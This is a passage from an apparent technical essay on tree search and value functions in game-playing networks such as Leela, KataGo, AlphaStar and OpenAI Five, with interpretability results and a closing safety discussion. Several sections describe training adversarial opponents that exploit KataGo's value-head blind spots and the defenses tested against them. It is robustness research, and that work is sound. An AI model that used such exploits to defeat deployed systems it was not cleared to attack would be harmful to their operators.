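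The finished network chooses its moves from the policy head alone, but during the additional training the value head scored every move the network made, and those scores supplied the training signal. Neither the additional training nor the final play used search.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* does not report how the retrained network plays with search, so it is unclear whether the search gap shrank. If strength with search rose as much as raw strength, the gap would be unchanged. Strength with search might even have fallen, since AlphaGo's reinforcement-learning policy was better at raw play but worse at guiding a search.

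### Language models that write out their search

A language model can also learn to search on its own. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), by Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, compares this with a conventional search that runs outside the model. Both methods start from a language model trained on board games that can track the position, play legal moves and estimate values.

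In external search, a separate program runs MCTS and the language model guides it. The model also predicts the position that follows each move, so the search needs no game engine. This resembles MuZero, with a language model in place of the specialized network. In internal search, the model writes out a search tree as text before it chooses a move, without a separate search program. It has learned from examples how to explore continuations, much as other language models learn to write out their reasoning step by step.

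Schultz and colleagues tested the methods in chess, Connect Four, Hex and Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Search substantially improved the base model's play. In chess, the model with search reached what they describe as grandmaster level, while considering a number of positions closer to a human's than to a conventional engine's.

Internal search moves the search procedure into the network's weights, but the program still has to carry it out for every move. A language model runs its network once for each token it writes, so a larger written tree takes more computation, just as a larger MCTS tree does. AlphaZero's policy head and the ChessBench networks are instead trained to reproduce the result of a search without going through its steps.

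A program can therefore depend heavily on search without having a separate search algorithm. Researchers would have to compare the model's play when it writes out a search tree with its play when it must name a move immediately to measure how much it depends on search. If training on its own written searches then made its immediate moves as strong as the moves it chooses after writing out a tree, the model would have learned the results of the search as well as the method.

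## What the network computes in a single evaluation

A network that plays without a tree search could still do some searching inside its layers. Experiments on Leela's T82 network show that it uses information about future moves. On difficult puzzles, its choice of move depends heavily on the square it should move to on its following turn. Nobody has shown that it compares several lines by their outcomes, as a tree search does.

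### Evidence that the network represents future moves

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that simple rules of thumb would get wrong. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as one move. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller Leela network could solve and those that T82 got wrong, which left about 22,500.

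This filter favors sacrifices. In 83 percent of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures the piece that moved there. The figure was 47 percent before filtering. The effects described below were weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square, so they may not be typical of the network's play in quieter positions.

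T82 keeps separate activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, for each of the 64 squares. The researchers could therefore test which squares matter with a method called activation patching. They made a small change to a puzzle, such as removing a pawn, and ran the network on both versions. Then they ran the original again, replacing one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered version. If the network gave the winning move a lower probability, that square had held information the network needed. To avoid measuring simple heuristics, they chose changes that strongly affected T82 but barely affected the smaller network.

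The researchers measured the effects in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. The third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. At layer 10 (the layers run from 0 to 14), patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to cut a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares not directly involved in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

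The policy head scores a move using the squares where it starts and ends, so information about the third move has to reach one of the first move's squares. Head 12 in layer 12 moves some of this information. Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. When the one entry that passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square was set to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

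Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads. When the third move was a rook move, for example, they blocked the rook heads from passing on information from that move's landing square. Blocking the heads that matched the moving piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles with a continuation longer than three moves. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

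The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts information from the network's activations. Given the landing square of the first move, the probe identified the landing square of the third with 92 percent accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15 percent for probes trained on a network with random weights. The evidence that the network's choice depends on this information comes from patching and ablation, since a probe shows only that the information is present.

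In the first version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues describe this as look-ahead in the policy network, but in the conference version they attribute it to the "policy and value network".

### One line or several

A search follows several first moves and the replies to them, and compares where they lead. A player who notices only that a knight sacrifice allows a rook to give checkmate has looked ahead along one line but has not searched. Jenner and colleagues tested only the correct line in each puzzle, which they list as a limitation.

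*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer and branching lines. Probes could still find traces of the seventh move, though with low accuracy. Head 12 in layer 12 also appeared to pass back information from the fifth and seventh moves, and it responded to similar patterns of squares whether they occurred early or late in the line. However, its importance varied greatly with the type of puzzle and was greatest when the line ended in checkmate.

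To test whether the network compares move sequences, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, each of which the network chose about half the time. Patching the landing square of the third move in B's sequence often made A more likely, and doing the same for A's sequence often made B more likely. Cruz concludes that the network considers several move sequences.

The result shows that the network represents the continuations of both moves, but its layers need not compare them. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one. If only A and B have a realistic chance, the log odds of A equal A's score minus B's. Lowering B's score therefore raises A's log odds by the same amount, even if the calculations for the two moves never interact. Cruz also found that head 12 appears to pass information back separately along each line.

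The evidence is also incomplete on how the network handles the opponent's replies. In a tree search, a move's value is its result after the opponent's best reply. Yet patching the landing square of the opponent's first or second reply (the second or fourth move) had no significant direct effect in any of Cruz's puzzle types where that square was distinct from the others, although probes could detect those moves. This may be partly because the filter keeps only puzzles in which a weak network already finds the opponent's reply. The experiments therefore can't show whether T82 compares several replies when the best one is hard to find.

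p.b. (2024), in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, disputes that the network runs a look-ahead algorithm at all. On this view, T82 has learned to recognize complicated patterns that span several moves, including which squares certain pieces will need to reach. Such a pattern would also depend on the third move's landing square, so patching and probing would give the same results.

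The objection is strong because none of these experiments identifies the steps of an algorithm. Head 12 responds to the same pattern at different depths, which suggests a reusable procedure, but its dependence on puzzle type and checkmate better fits a collection of patterns. Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. In a post about their paper, Jenner and colleagues call the evidence for look-ahead clear but the results only mildly useful for AI safety.

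Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three of Jenner and colleagues' analyses and found similar patterns. They used T82 as released, which takes the previous seven positions as input, whereas Jenner and colleagues had fine-tuned it to ignore those positions.

### How playing strength grows through the layers

Sandmann and colleagues also extracted a policy from each layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and passing the result to the policy head, a technique called the logit lens. They then entered the policies in a tournament with 400 games per pair and anchored the ratings to T82's earlier rating of 2,292.

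| Policy read after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (complete network) | 2,268 |

Six middle layers add only 124 points, and the last three add 1,151. The final layer alone adds 598, slightly more than the 566 points that T82 gained from a search of 400 simulations. The ratings for the earlier layers may be too low, because the policy head was trained only on the final layer's output, and the middle layers may contain useful information in a form that the policy head cannot use.

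The ranking of moves in the early and middle layers also has almost no correlation with the final ranking. A tree search that steadily narrowed its candidates would not produce this pattern, but many other procedures might not either, so the pattern doesn't show which procedure the network uses.

### Forgotten puzzles

The final layers make the network much stronger overall, but they also discard some correct solutions. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the winning move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using Jenner and colleagues' filters, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. To exclude puzzles in which a layer had picked the right move by luck, they also required that, for the forgotten set, the network give every later move by the player more than 50 percent probability once the earlier moves had been made.

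In one example, White can force checkmate by giving up the queen with a capture on c8. The probability of that move falls from 54 percent after layer 13 to 29 percent in the final output, while the probability of a safer-looking capture on a7, which loses, rises from 23 to 64 percent.

This case is typical. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68 percent the network plays a quiet move instead. Almost half of the solutions end in checkmate. The network often loses the solution very late. 63 percent of these puzzles are still solved after the final layer's attention step, when only that layer's feed-forward step remains.

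The look-ahead signals are still present in the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues patched the third move's landing square and found an unusually large effect in 86 percent of the forgotten puzzles they could test this way. Among the puzzles with this effect, they took those in which the correct move still ranked first after layer 13 and zeroed the key entry in head 12 of layer 12. The correct move lost first place in 30 percent of them, compared with 10 percent when they zeroed all the other entries instead. Zeroing a similar entry in a second head as well raised the figure to 44 percent. The information may have other routes, so these are minimum estimates of how often the solution depends on look-ahead. Many solutions could still have come from simpler patterns.

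Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the final layers favor safe moves. To test this, they used terms from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated

expected change = Σ π(m) · Δc(m)

where π(m) is the probability of move m and Δc(m) is how much the move changes the term. Early and middle layers favored moves that created threats, and late layers gave more weight to the player's own safety.

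They next calculated a change to the activations that would make the complete network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and applied it at layer 13. They chose the strength of the change using a general set of 10,000 puzzles. On the separate forgotten set, the change recovered 71.7 percent of the solutions.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes. But the intervention does more than uncover solutions the network had already found, because with it the network also solved 34 percent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. Puzzles tend to reward forcing moves, so a push toward aggression will help more there than in ordinary games. Even on the general set, the network solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 it had previously solved.

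The network was not trained to avoid these sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles with its original training settings, it gave the correct move an average of 93 percent of the visits. If these positions had come up in training, the policy head's target would have been the right move. They most likely never did, and the network applied a tendency that works well in the positions it trained on.

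### What the value head adds after the move

In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the one after the policy head's choice. In the queen sacrifice example, it gives White a 100 percent chance of winning after the capture on c8 and 0.3 percent after the capture on a7, so one-move value play would find the checkmate immediately.

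It would be natural to conclude that the value head had detected the win all along and the policy head had ignored it. But the preference appears only when the program makes each move and evaluates the new position. When both heads evaluate the original position, they largely agree:

| Puzzles | Win, before the move | Draw, before | Loss, before | Win, after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
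| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

The low value before the move is about what one would expect from the policy head's own choices. If a player picks moves according to the probabilities π, the value of a position should equal the average value of the positions that follow:

V(s) = Σ π(m) · V(position after m)

For the forgotten puzzles, this average gives a 23.0 percent chance of winning, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6 percent. The policy head gives the correct move an average probability of 16.9 percent, and the value head gives that move a 75.7 percent chance of winning, so it contributes 12.8 of the 23.0 percentage points. The value head seems to predict the result of playing as the policy head would, including its mistakes.

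The disagreement therefore comes from a second evaluation, made on a different and usually easier position. This helps explain why one-move value play can improve on raw policy play.

The 97.0 percent figure probably overstates how often this would work. The filter kept only puzzles in which the network plays the rest of the solution well, and those are the positions it should evaluate most accurately. One-move value play also has to rank the correct move above every legal alternative, while the 97.0 percent comes from comparing only two moves. A program might still correct many mistakes with little computation by evaluating only the policy head's top few moves, because when BT4's policy head got a puzzle position wrong, the right move was usually its second choice.

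A tree search also uses these later evaluations, but it must first reach the right move. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's normal search on the forgotten puzzles, once with the final policy and once with the policy read after layer 13. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the program played the correct first move.

| Search budget (nodes) | Final policy | Policy after layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
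| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With eight nodes, the search recovers just over half of the solutions, because a low policy probability delays visits to the right move. The layer 13 policy does better than the final policy on these puzzles only because they were chosen from the ones the final policy gets wrong. On the solved puzzles, the layer 13 policy's top move is right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the final policy.

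### Tracing a decision through BT4

In April 2026, Lin and colleagues examined the stronger BT4 network by approximating each attention and feed-forward step with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features have a clear meaning, such as "a square the opponent's rook defends along its row". They could identify the features behind each candidate move by removing a feature's contribution and measuring the change in the move's probability.

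The main example is a position where White can checkmate in one move by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move 28.8 percent, less than the 35.8 percent it gives to a pawn capture on g7. The checkmate works because a white bishop on d3 protects the queen and a black rook on f7 does not defend h7.

The network represents both facts. Lin and colleagues found three attention features that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7, and cutting that connection lowered the checkmate's probability from 28.8 to 23.4 percent. Subtracting twice the features' contribution lowered it to 0.7 percent, but that does more than remove the information, because it pushes the activations in the opposite direction. When the researchers made the network represent h7 as defended by the rook, the probability fell to 9.3 percent.

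The network gave the winning move a lower probability because of a white pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate. Removing the pawn raised the probability to 91.7 percent, and keeping the pawn but removing the feature that detects it raised it to 90.6 percent. Lin and colleagues attribute the mistake to too much weight on defense. This resembles the preference for safety in T82, although their detailed account covers only one position.

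They also compared the 100 most influential features for the network's top two moves across many positions. On average, the two moves shared roughly 13 of their 100 features, or 7 percent of the distinct features in the two lists combined. When the network strongly preferred one move, the moves shared about three. Some separation is expected because the policy head scores each move from its own start and end squares. Still, the result suggests that BT4 works on candidate moves largely in parallel and leaves much of the comparison to the final scores. That would also explain Cruz's results without a search that moves back and forth between alternatives.

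### Whether the policy contains an evaluation

BT4 contains features that track the overall evaluation. One in layer 14 activates across the board when the network's predicted value is above 0.8, and another when it is below −0.8. These features are weak evidence that the policy head ranks moves by estimating how good each resulting position is, because the value head gets its information from the same body and training would almost inevitably produce them there. Similar features in a network trained only to predict moves would be much stronger evidence that choosing moves well requires an evaluation.

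If the policy head ranked moves by accurately predicting what the value head would return after each one, it would prefer the correct move to its actual choice in 97 percent of forgotten puzzles. So either its predictions are much less accurate than a real second evaluation, or it ranks moves in some other way.

The steering experiment does not show whether the network adds up safety and threats in one internal score or has many separate habits that happen to favor safe moves. Sandmann and colleagues found their directions by calculating what would change the policy's preferences, and such directions could exist in either case. Failing to find a single score would not prove that none exists, since the network could spread it over many features and layers.

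None of these studies ran a more direct test, in which researchers would find a representation of how good the position after a particular move would be. They would then change that estimate while leaving the representation of the moves intact, and check whether the network's preference changed by the expected amount across many kinds of positions.

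## What search does when the value function is wrong

A search that plays the move with the highest estimated value will often play one that the value head overrates. Opponents trained to exploit KataGo's mistakes won less often when it searched more, although a longer search compares more estimates and so could in principle make this problem worse. KataGo still made some of those mistakes with 10 million visits per move, far more than the 128 or so it needs to surpass the best humans.

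### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose a position has 20 legal moves, all equally good, and the value head's error on each one is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each estimate is then right on average, but the highest of the 20 is not, because a move gets to the top by having a large positive error. With n moves, the average overestimate is

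σ · ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a draw below x. For 20 moves this comes to 1.87σ. It grows slowly, from 0.56σ for two moves to 2.51σ for 100.

If the moves are equally good, the program misjudges its chances but doesn't choose a worse move. If one move is better than the other 19 by σ, it gets the highest estimate only 23 percent of the time, so the program usually plays a worse one. A large error on a single terrible move does even more harm, and the edge instantiation argument is about this kind of case.

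One-move value play takes this kind of maximum. Looking at the opponent's replies pushes the error the other way, because the program then scores each move by the reply with the lowest value, which is often an underestimate. With 20 replies to each of 20 moves, all equally good and with independent errors, the minimax value of the position is about 1.0σ too low.

### How MCTS limits the damage

MCTS rates a move by the average of the values found below it. If the errors were independent, averaging 100 of them would cut the standard deviation to a tenth, and the best of 20 moves would look only 0.19σ too good. Neighboring positions share most of their stones or pieces, however, so the value head tends to make similar errors on them. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n evaluations has a standard deviation of

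σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the errors in the value head's evaluations each have standard deviation σ and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 evaluations reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.71σ, and averaging a million reduces it hardly any further. Averaging does not reduce an error that the value head repeats in every position below a move.

The policy head partly protects against moves that only the value head rates highly, because a low prior delays a move's first visit, as in the two-move example.

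Search is best protected from value function errors when a simulation reaches a finished position, because the program then uses the actual result instead of an estimate. As Wang and colleagues describe it, KataGo's search counts the result again each time it revisits that position, so an exact result close to the root can soon outweigh many wrong estimates.

### Game trees where deeper search plays worse

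Deeper search can make decisions worse even when nobody is trying to exploit the program. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) analyzed a family of artificial games in which every position is a win for one side and the evaluation errors are independent. Wherever a player's choice matters, m moves keep the win and n moves lose it. Nau considered searches that stop before the end of the game. He proved that for almost every evaluation function, and all but finitely many values of m and n, searching deeper with minimax brings the chance of a correct choice toward m / (m + n), the same as choosing at random.

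The simplest of these games has two moves in every position. If the evaluation is right about 90 percent of positions, Nau's model gives these chances of finding the winning move:

| Search depth in moves | Chance of a correct choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 7 | 64% |
| 9 | 57% |

As the search deepens, both moves become more likely to get the same minimax value, which leaves the program no basis for choosing between them.

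Nau pointed out that chess and checkers programs did not behave like this. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), the most common explanation is that nearby positions in real games depend on each other. A player who is a rook ahead will usually still be a rook ahead a few moves later, whereas in Nau's trees a win can be next to a loss at every level. But Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found situations where looking ahead hurt in two chess endgames, a modified version of the sowing game kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle.

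Those results concern minimax. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, showed that the averaging in MCTS can also make longer searches choose worse moves. They generated artificial games with an adjustable critical rate, the probability that a move other than one designated correct move throws away a win. They ran searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations on 500 games for each combination of settings. When the critical rate was 1, so that only one move kept the win, longer searches chose worse moves under every setting in their main experiments. At 0.9, the effect depended on the number of legal moves and how widely the search explored, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

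They also proved that with a critical rate of 1 and enough exploration, the decline occurs even if every evaluation is correct. Minimax would choose correctly with the same evaluations, but a search that explores very widely fills in the tree evenly, so a move's average reflects the share of winning positions below it. Deep in the tree, this share is almost the same whether the first move was good or bad. With 20 legal moves per position, the difference shrinks twentyfold at each level.

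Chess has many unforgiving positions. Nguyen and Ramanujan used Stockfish to estimate critical rates, and the estimates were above 0.9 for 40 to 50 percent of the chess positions they sampled. But their search had no policy head. AlphaZero-style programs put most of their visits into a few strong replies, which keeps the average value much closer to the result of best play. It is not known whether those programs have the same problem. The closest parallel in KataGo is the decline that Husna and Müller saw on hard endgame puzzles.

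### Two opponents trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained opponents against a fixed copy of KataGo's 40-block network, rewarding them only for beating it. Each opponent used a small 6-block network and normally searched 600 visits per move. During search, the opponent predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own policy head.

One opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the rules of these games, two passes in a row end the game, and the program then scores the board as it stands, without removing stones that human players would agree are dead. The opponent secured one corner and scattered stones through KataGo's territory. KataGo passed, the opponent passed too, and the scattered stones stopped KataGo from scoring the areas around them. KataGo had trained under these scoring rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional features for playing by human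 conventions, so those conventions don't explain the early pass.

KataGo, playing without search, passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5 percent in every game, but it won only 1.2 percent of them. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points one move before losing by 86. The opponent's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so these positions are not inherently hard for a neural network to judge. Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo misjudged them because they were too unlike anything in its self-play games.

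The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early. This opponent lost every game against the changed program, and the team trained a new one. The new opponent gets KataGo to surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a closed loop. It gradually surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually have saved the loop with moves a beginner might find.

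| KataGo's visits per move | Early-passing opponent's wins | Cyclic opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 99.9% | 100% |
| 8 | 15.3% | |
| 32 | Almost none | |
| 4,096 | | 95.7% |
| 1 million | | 82% |
| 10 million | | 72% |

The drop to 15.3 percent overstates how much eight visits helped KataGo. The early-passing opponent was still using KataGo's raw policy to predict its replies, and those predictions were often wrong once KataGo searched. When the opponent also simulated KataGo's search, it won 87.8 percent of games at eight visits and 8 percent at 16. So a small search fixed the mistake, but it took about twice as many visits as the table suggests.

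KataGo did gain from searching more against the cyclic opponent, but slowly. Without the passing rule, it lost 97.3 percent of games at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it lost 72 percent. That improvement is worth about 41 Elo points per doubling of visits, compared with the roughly 150 that Wang and colleagues assume against ordinary opponents at large budgets. The results at 1 million and 10 million visits come from 50 games each, so the true loss rate at 10 million could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. The longest searches also ran 1,024 threads at once, which slightly weakens play for a given number of visits.

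Neither opponent is good at Go, and a novice on the research team beat both. The cyclic method doesn't depend on a particular sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned it from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each using 100,000 visits. An earlier attack by Timbers and colleagues on a copy of AlphaZero won 90 percent of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 percent when it used 800 visits.

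### Why search repaired one mistake and not the other

KataGo's early pass loses within two moves, because the game ends if the opponent also passes. Once a simulation follows that line, the search records an exact loss and averages it with the value head's 99.5 percent win estimate. Each further visit adds the same loss to the average.

The loop is captured several moves after KataGo's last chance to win. Wang and colleagues took 25 games that KataGo lost with a fairly small search and 25 that it lost with 10 million visits, and found the last move at which it could still have won. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after that point in the games with less search and 8.4 moves after it in the others. The opponent had gone on training against searches of up to 131,072 visits, and had apparently learned to set deeper traps. Two extra moves greatly increase the number of sequences to search.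 If each turn offers three plausible moves, there are 729 sequences of six moves and 6,561 of eight.

Until the search reaches the capture, averaging the value head's evaluations cannot remove the error, because nearly all of them share it. KataGo's value head typically gave KataGo more than a 99 percent chance of winning for most of the game, and this estimate often changed only one move before the capture.

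David Wu, KataGo's creator, hypothesizes that the error comes from counting a group's liberties, the empty points next to it, more than once. A group stays on the board as long as it has at least one liberty. To count liberties, the network has to pass information along the group from stone to stone, and around a loop that information may return to where it started and be counted again. In one real game position, changing the color of a single stone to break the loop drastically changed the evaluation of many KataGo networks, although it made no group safer or weaker. This shows that the loop causes the misjudgment, but not that the networks count liberties twice.

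Enough search can overcome the value function's error when the trap is shallow. Wang and colleagues took ten positions where KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. It found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

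### Defended networks

In December 2022, the KataGo project began starting about 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with these loops. By May 2023, the original cyclic opponent won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network using 32 visits. After further training, the opponent won 47 percent of games against the same network, even when the network used 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defenses. For one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo against the latest opponent and training the opponent against the new KataGo. The other was the program described earlier that uses a vision transformer instead of convolutional layers. They then trained new opponents against each defended network. The last column of the table converts the fall in the opponent's win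 rate into Elo points gained by the defended program.

| Defended network | Attack | Opponent's wins, smaller search | Opponent's wins, larger search | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% at 512 visits | | |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 37 |
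| Nine rounds | Cyclic | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, many stones open to capture | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 268 |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, opening with passes | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 304 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | | 78% at 65,536 | |

The 91 percent at 512 visits and the 56 percent at 65,536 come from different opponents playing different networks, so together they don't show how one attack's success changes with more search. The 91 percent comes from a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones and then cannot capture one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This attack also became much less effective when KataGo searched longer.

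Each defense worked against the attacks used to train it. After the nine rounds, the final network, with a modest search, lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier opponents. But the new opponents beat it with slightly different loops, and the strongest of them took about a quarter as much computation to train as the defended network. The defense also seems to have weakened the network in ordinary games. At 4,096 visits, the original undefended KataGo beat the final network in 66 percent of games.

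The vision transformer's losses make it unlikely that convolutional layers cause the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program only plays an opponent with the same blind spots. They did not test KataGo's larger 28-block networks.

The gains per doubling fit the idea that search can correct an error more easily when the consequences are fewer moves away. All five rows with a gain involve loops, but the gain varies tenfold. In the attack with many stones open to capture, KataGo's losing move fills one of the loop's last liberties, and the opponent captures the loop on the next turn. A short search reaches that capture, and extra search helped KataGo more against this attack than it does against ordinary opponents.

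### Whether a program's own search seeks out errors

An opponent can exploit errors in a program's evaluation, or the program's own search can lead it into them. The KataGo experiments are strong evidence of the first danger. Small networks, trained with a fraction of KataGo's computation, learned to steer games toward errors that years of self-play and human use had not exposed.

KataGo lost less often with more search in every comparison above, whereas it should have lost more often if its own search were leading it into these losses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this improvement may come from the opponents, which predicted a searching KataGo less accurately and had trained against particular search budgets. More search also led to better moves in the ten fixed positions, where there was no opponent to affect the result.

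Loops are a poor test of steering, however. The value head gives a doomed loop the same rating as an ordinary safe group, so this error does little to make KataGo's search favor building a loop. A better test, which neither team ran, would use games against ordinary opponents and check whether KataGo's estimate for its chosen move is more inflated, compared with the eventual results, when it searches longer.

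The clearest sign of steering comes from the MuZero experiments described earlier. When Hamrick and colleagues searched without the policy head's guidance, play collapsed. The search was then free to explore rarely played actions, where they suspected the value head was least accurate. KataGo's policy head does guide its search, which also uses exact results when it reaches the end of the game. This may be why more search helped KataGo even against opponents built to exploit its value head.

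## Whether capable systems will keep a separate value function

Search makes Go and chess programs much stronger, and it helped KataGo even against opponents trained to exploit its value head. These results suggest a prediction about AI in general: capable systems will keep a separate value function, because a search can use it to find better actions. Errors in that function could then do a lot of damage, since the search looks for whatever the function rates highest. The prediction depends on four claims:

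1. Searching against an evaluation adds a lot of strength.
2. Developers keep what adds strength.
3. The evaluation stays a distinct component that a search can optimize against.
4. What is true of games carries over to open-ended tasks.

The measured gaps are good evidence for the first claim in Go and chess. The other three hold only in part. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions without using tree search during the match. A trained policy can reproduce an evaluation's mistakes without using the evaluation. Few tasks outside games have exact rules, fast simulation and a definite final score. The prediction is most likely to come true for tasks that have all three.

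### Arguments for and against the prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument about *edge instantiation* applies to any agent with at least one stage that strongly prefers some solutions to others, whether or not the agent has a separate value function. Suppose designers build an agent to fill a cauldron, and it accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999 instead of looking for the best plan. Pouring four buckets of water into the cauldron passes this test, and so does flooding the room. If one of the routines that propose plans happens to minimize its own use of disk space, and the flooding plan takes up less, the agent may flood the room, even though the value function played no part in choosing between the two plans.

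So Yudkowsky's worry would remain even if the prediction failed. His argument has its own premises, which results from games can't settle. One is that a powerful optimizer will not favor what people meant unless they build it to do so. Another is that human values are too complex to specify fully in a simple formula.

Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, proposes building safer systems by keeping AlphaGo Zero's training loop, in which the policy learns to imitate a search, but replacing the search with another way of improving the policy. A question-answering system, for example, could break a question into parts, answer each part with its current policy, and learn to give the combined answer directly. Developers would need a way of improving the policy that preserves its aims, instead of a reward function that captures what people care about. Christiano thinks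 that letting a well-intentioned policy think for longer might preserve its aims, but that using MCTS to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not.

Christiano therefore agrees that searching against a simple evaluation is dangerous, but sees another way to build capable systems. The obvious difficulty is competition. One commenter on the post doubted that developers who restrict themselves to safe training methods could keep up with the rest. The commenter guessed there was a 10 percent chance that an aligned agent of this kind would take at most five times as long to build as an unrestricted one. The systems developers have built are better evidence than this guess of what they keep and leave out.

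### Strong programs that play without a tree search

A network can be strong on its own even when search adds a lot of strength. AlphaGo Zero's raw policy played at roughly professional level. In other games, developers have trained strong programs that never used tree search during play.

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players build an economy and an army and see only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) gives the number of possible choices at each step as about 10^26. AlphaStar's policy network takes in everything the player has observed since the start of the game and selects an action. The network first learned to imitate moves from 971,000 human games, then trained for 44 days in a league of agents, some of which specialized in finding the others'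 weaknesses. On the official online ladder, AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players.

AlphaStar uses its value function only in training. The function predicts the result of the game, and training makes actions more likely if they turn out better than predicted. To improve the predictions, the team also gave the function the opponent's observations, which raised the trained agent's average win rate from 22 to 82 percent in a simplified test. AlphaStar could not use this value function in a real match because it cannot see what the opponent sees. Vinyals and colleagues describe value functions as unnecessary after training, and AlphaStar needs only 55 million of its 139 million weights to play.

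In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which controls each hero with a copy of the same network. Every copy acts 7.5 times a second by drawing an action from the policy's probabilities. One large memory layer feeds both the policy output and a value output, and training uses the value output to judge how well actions worked. OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes. In April 2019, after ten months of training, it beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public, although in 3,140 of those wins the human side abandoned the game.

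OpenAI did use search for one part of Dota 2, in which the teams take turns choosing heroes before play begins. In its account of a 2018 exhibition, OpenAI said it had added an output estimating the probability of winning, originally to see what the network was predicting. According to gwern, in *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, the program chose its heroes with a simple tree search that used this estimate. Choosing heroes is the part of Dota 2 most like a board game, because it is a short series of moves that both teams can see, with exact rules.

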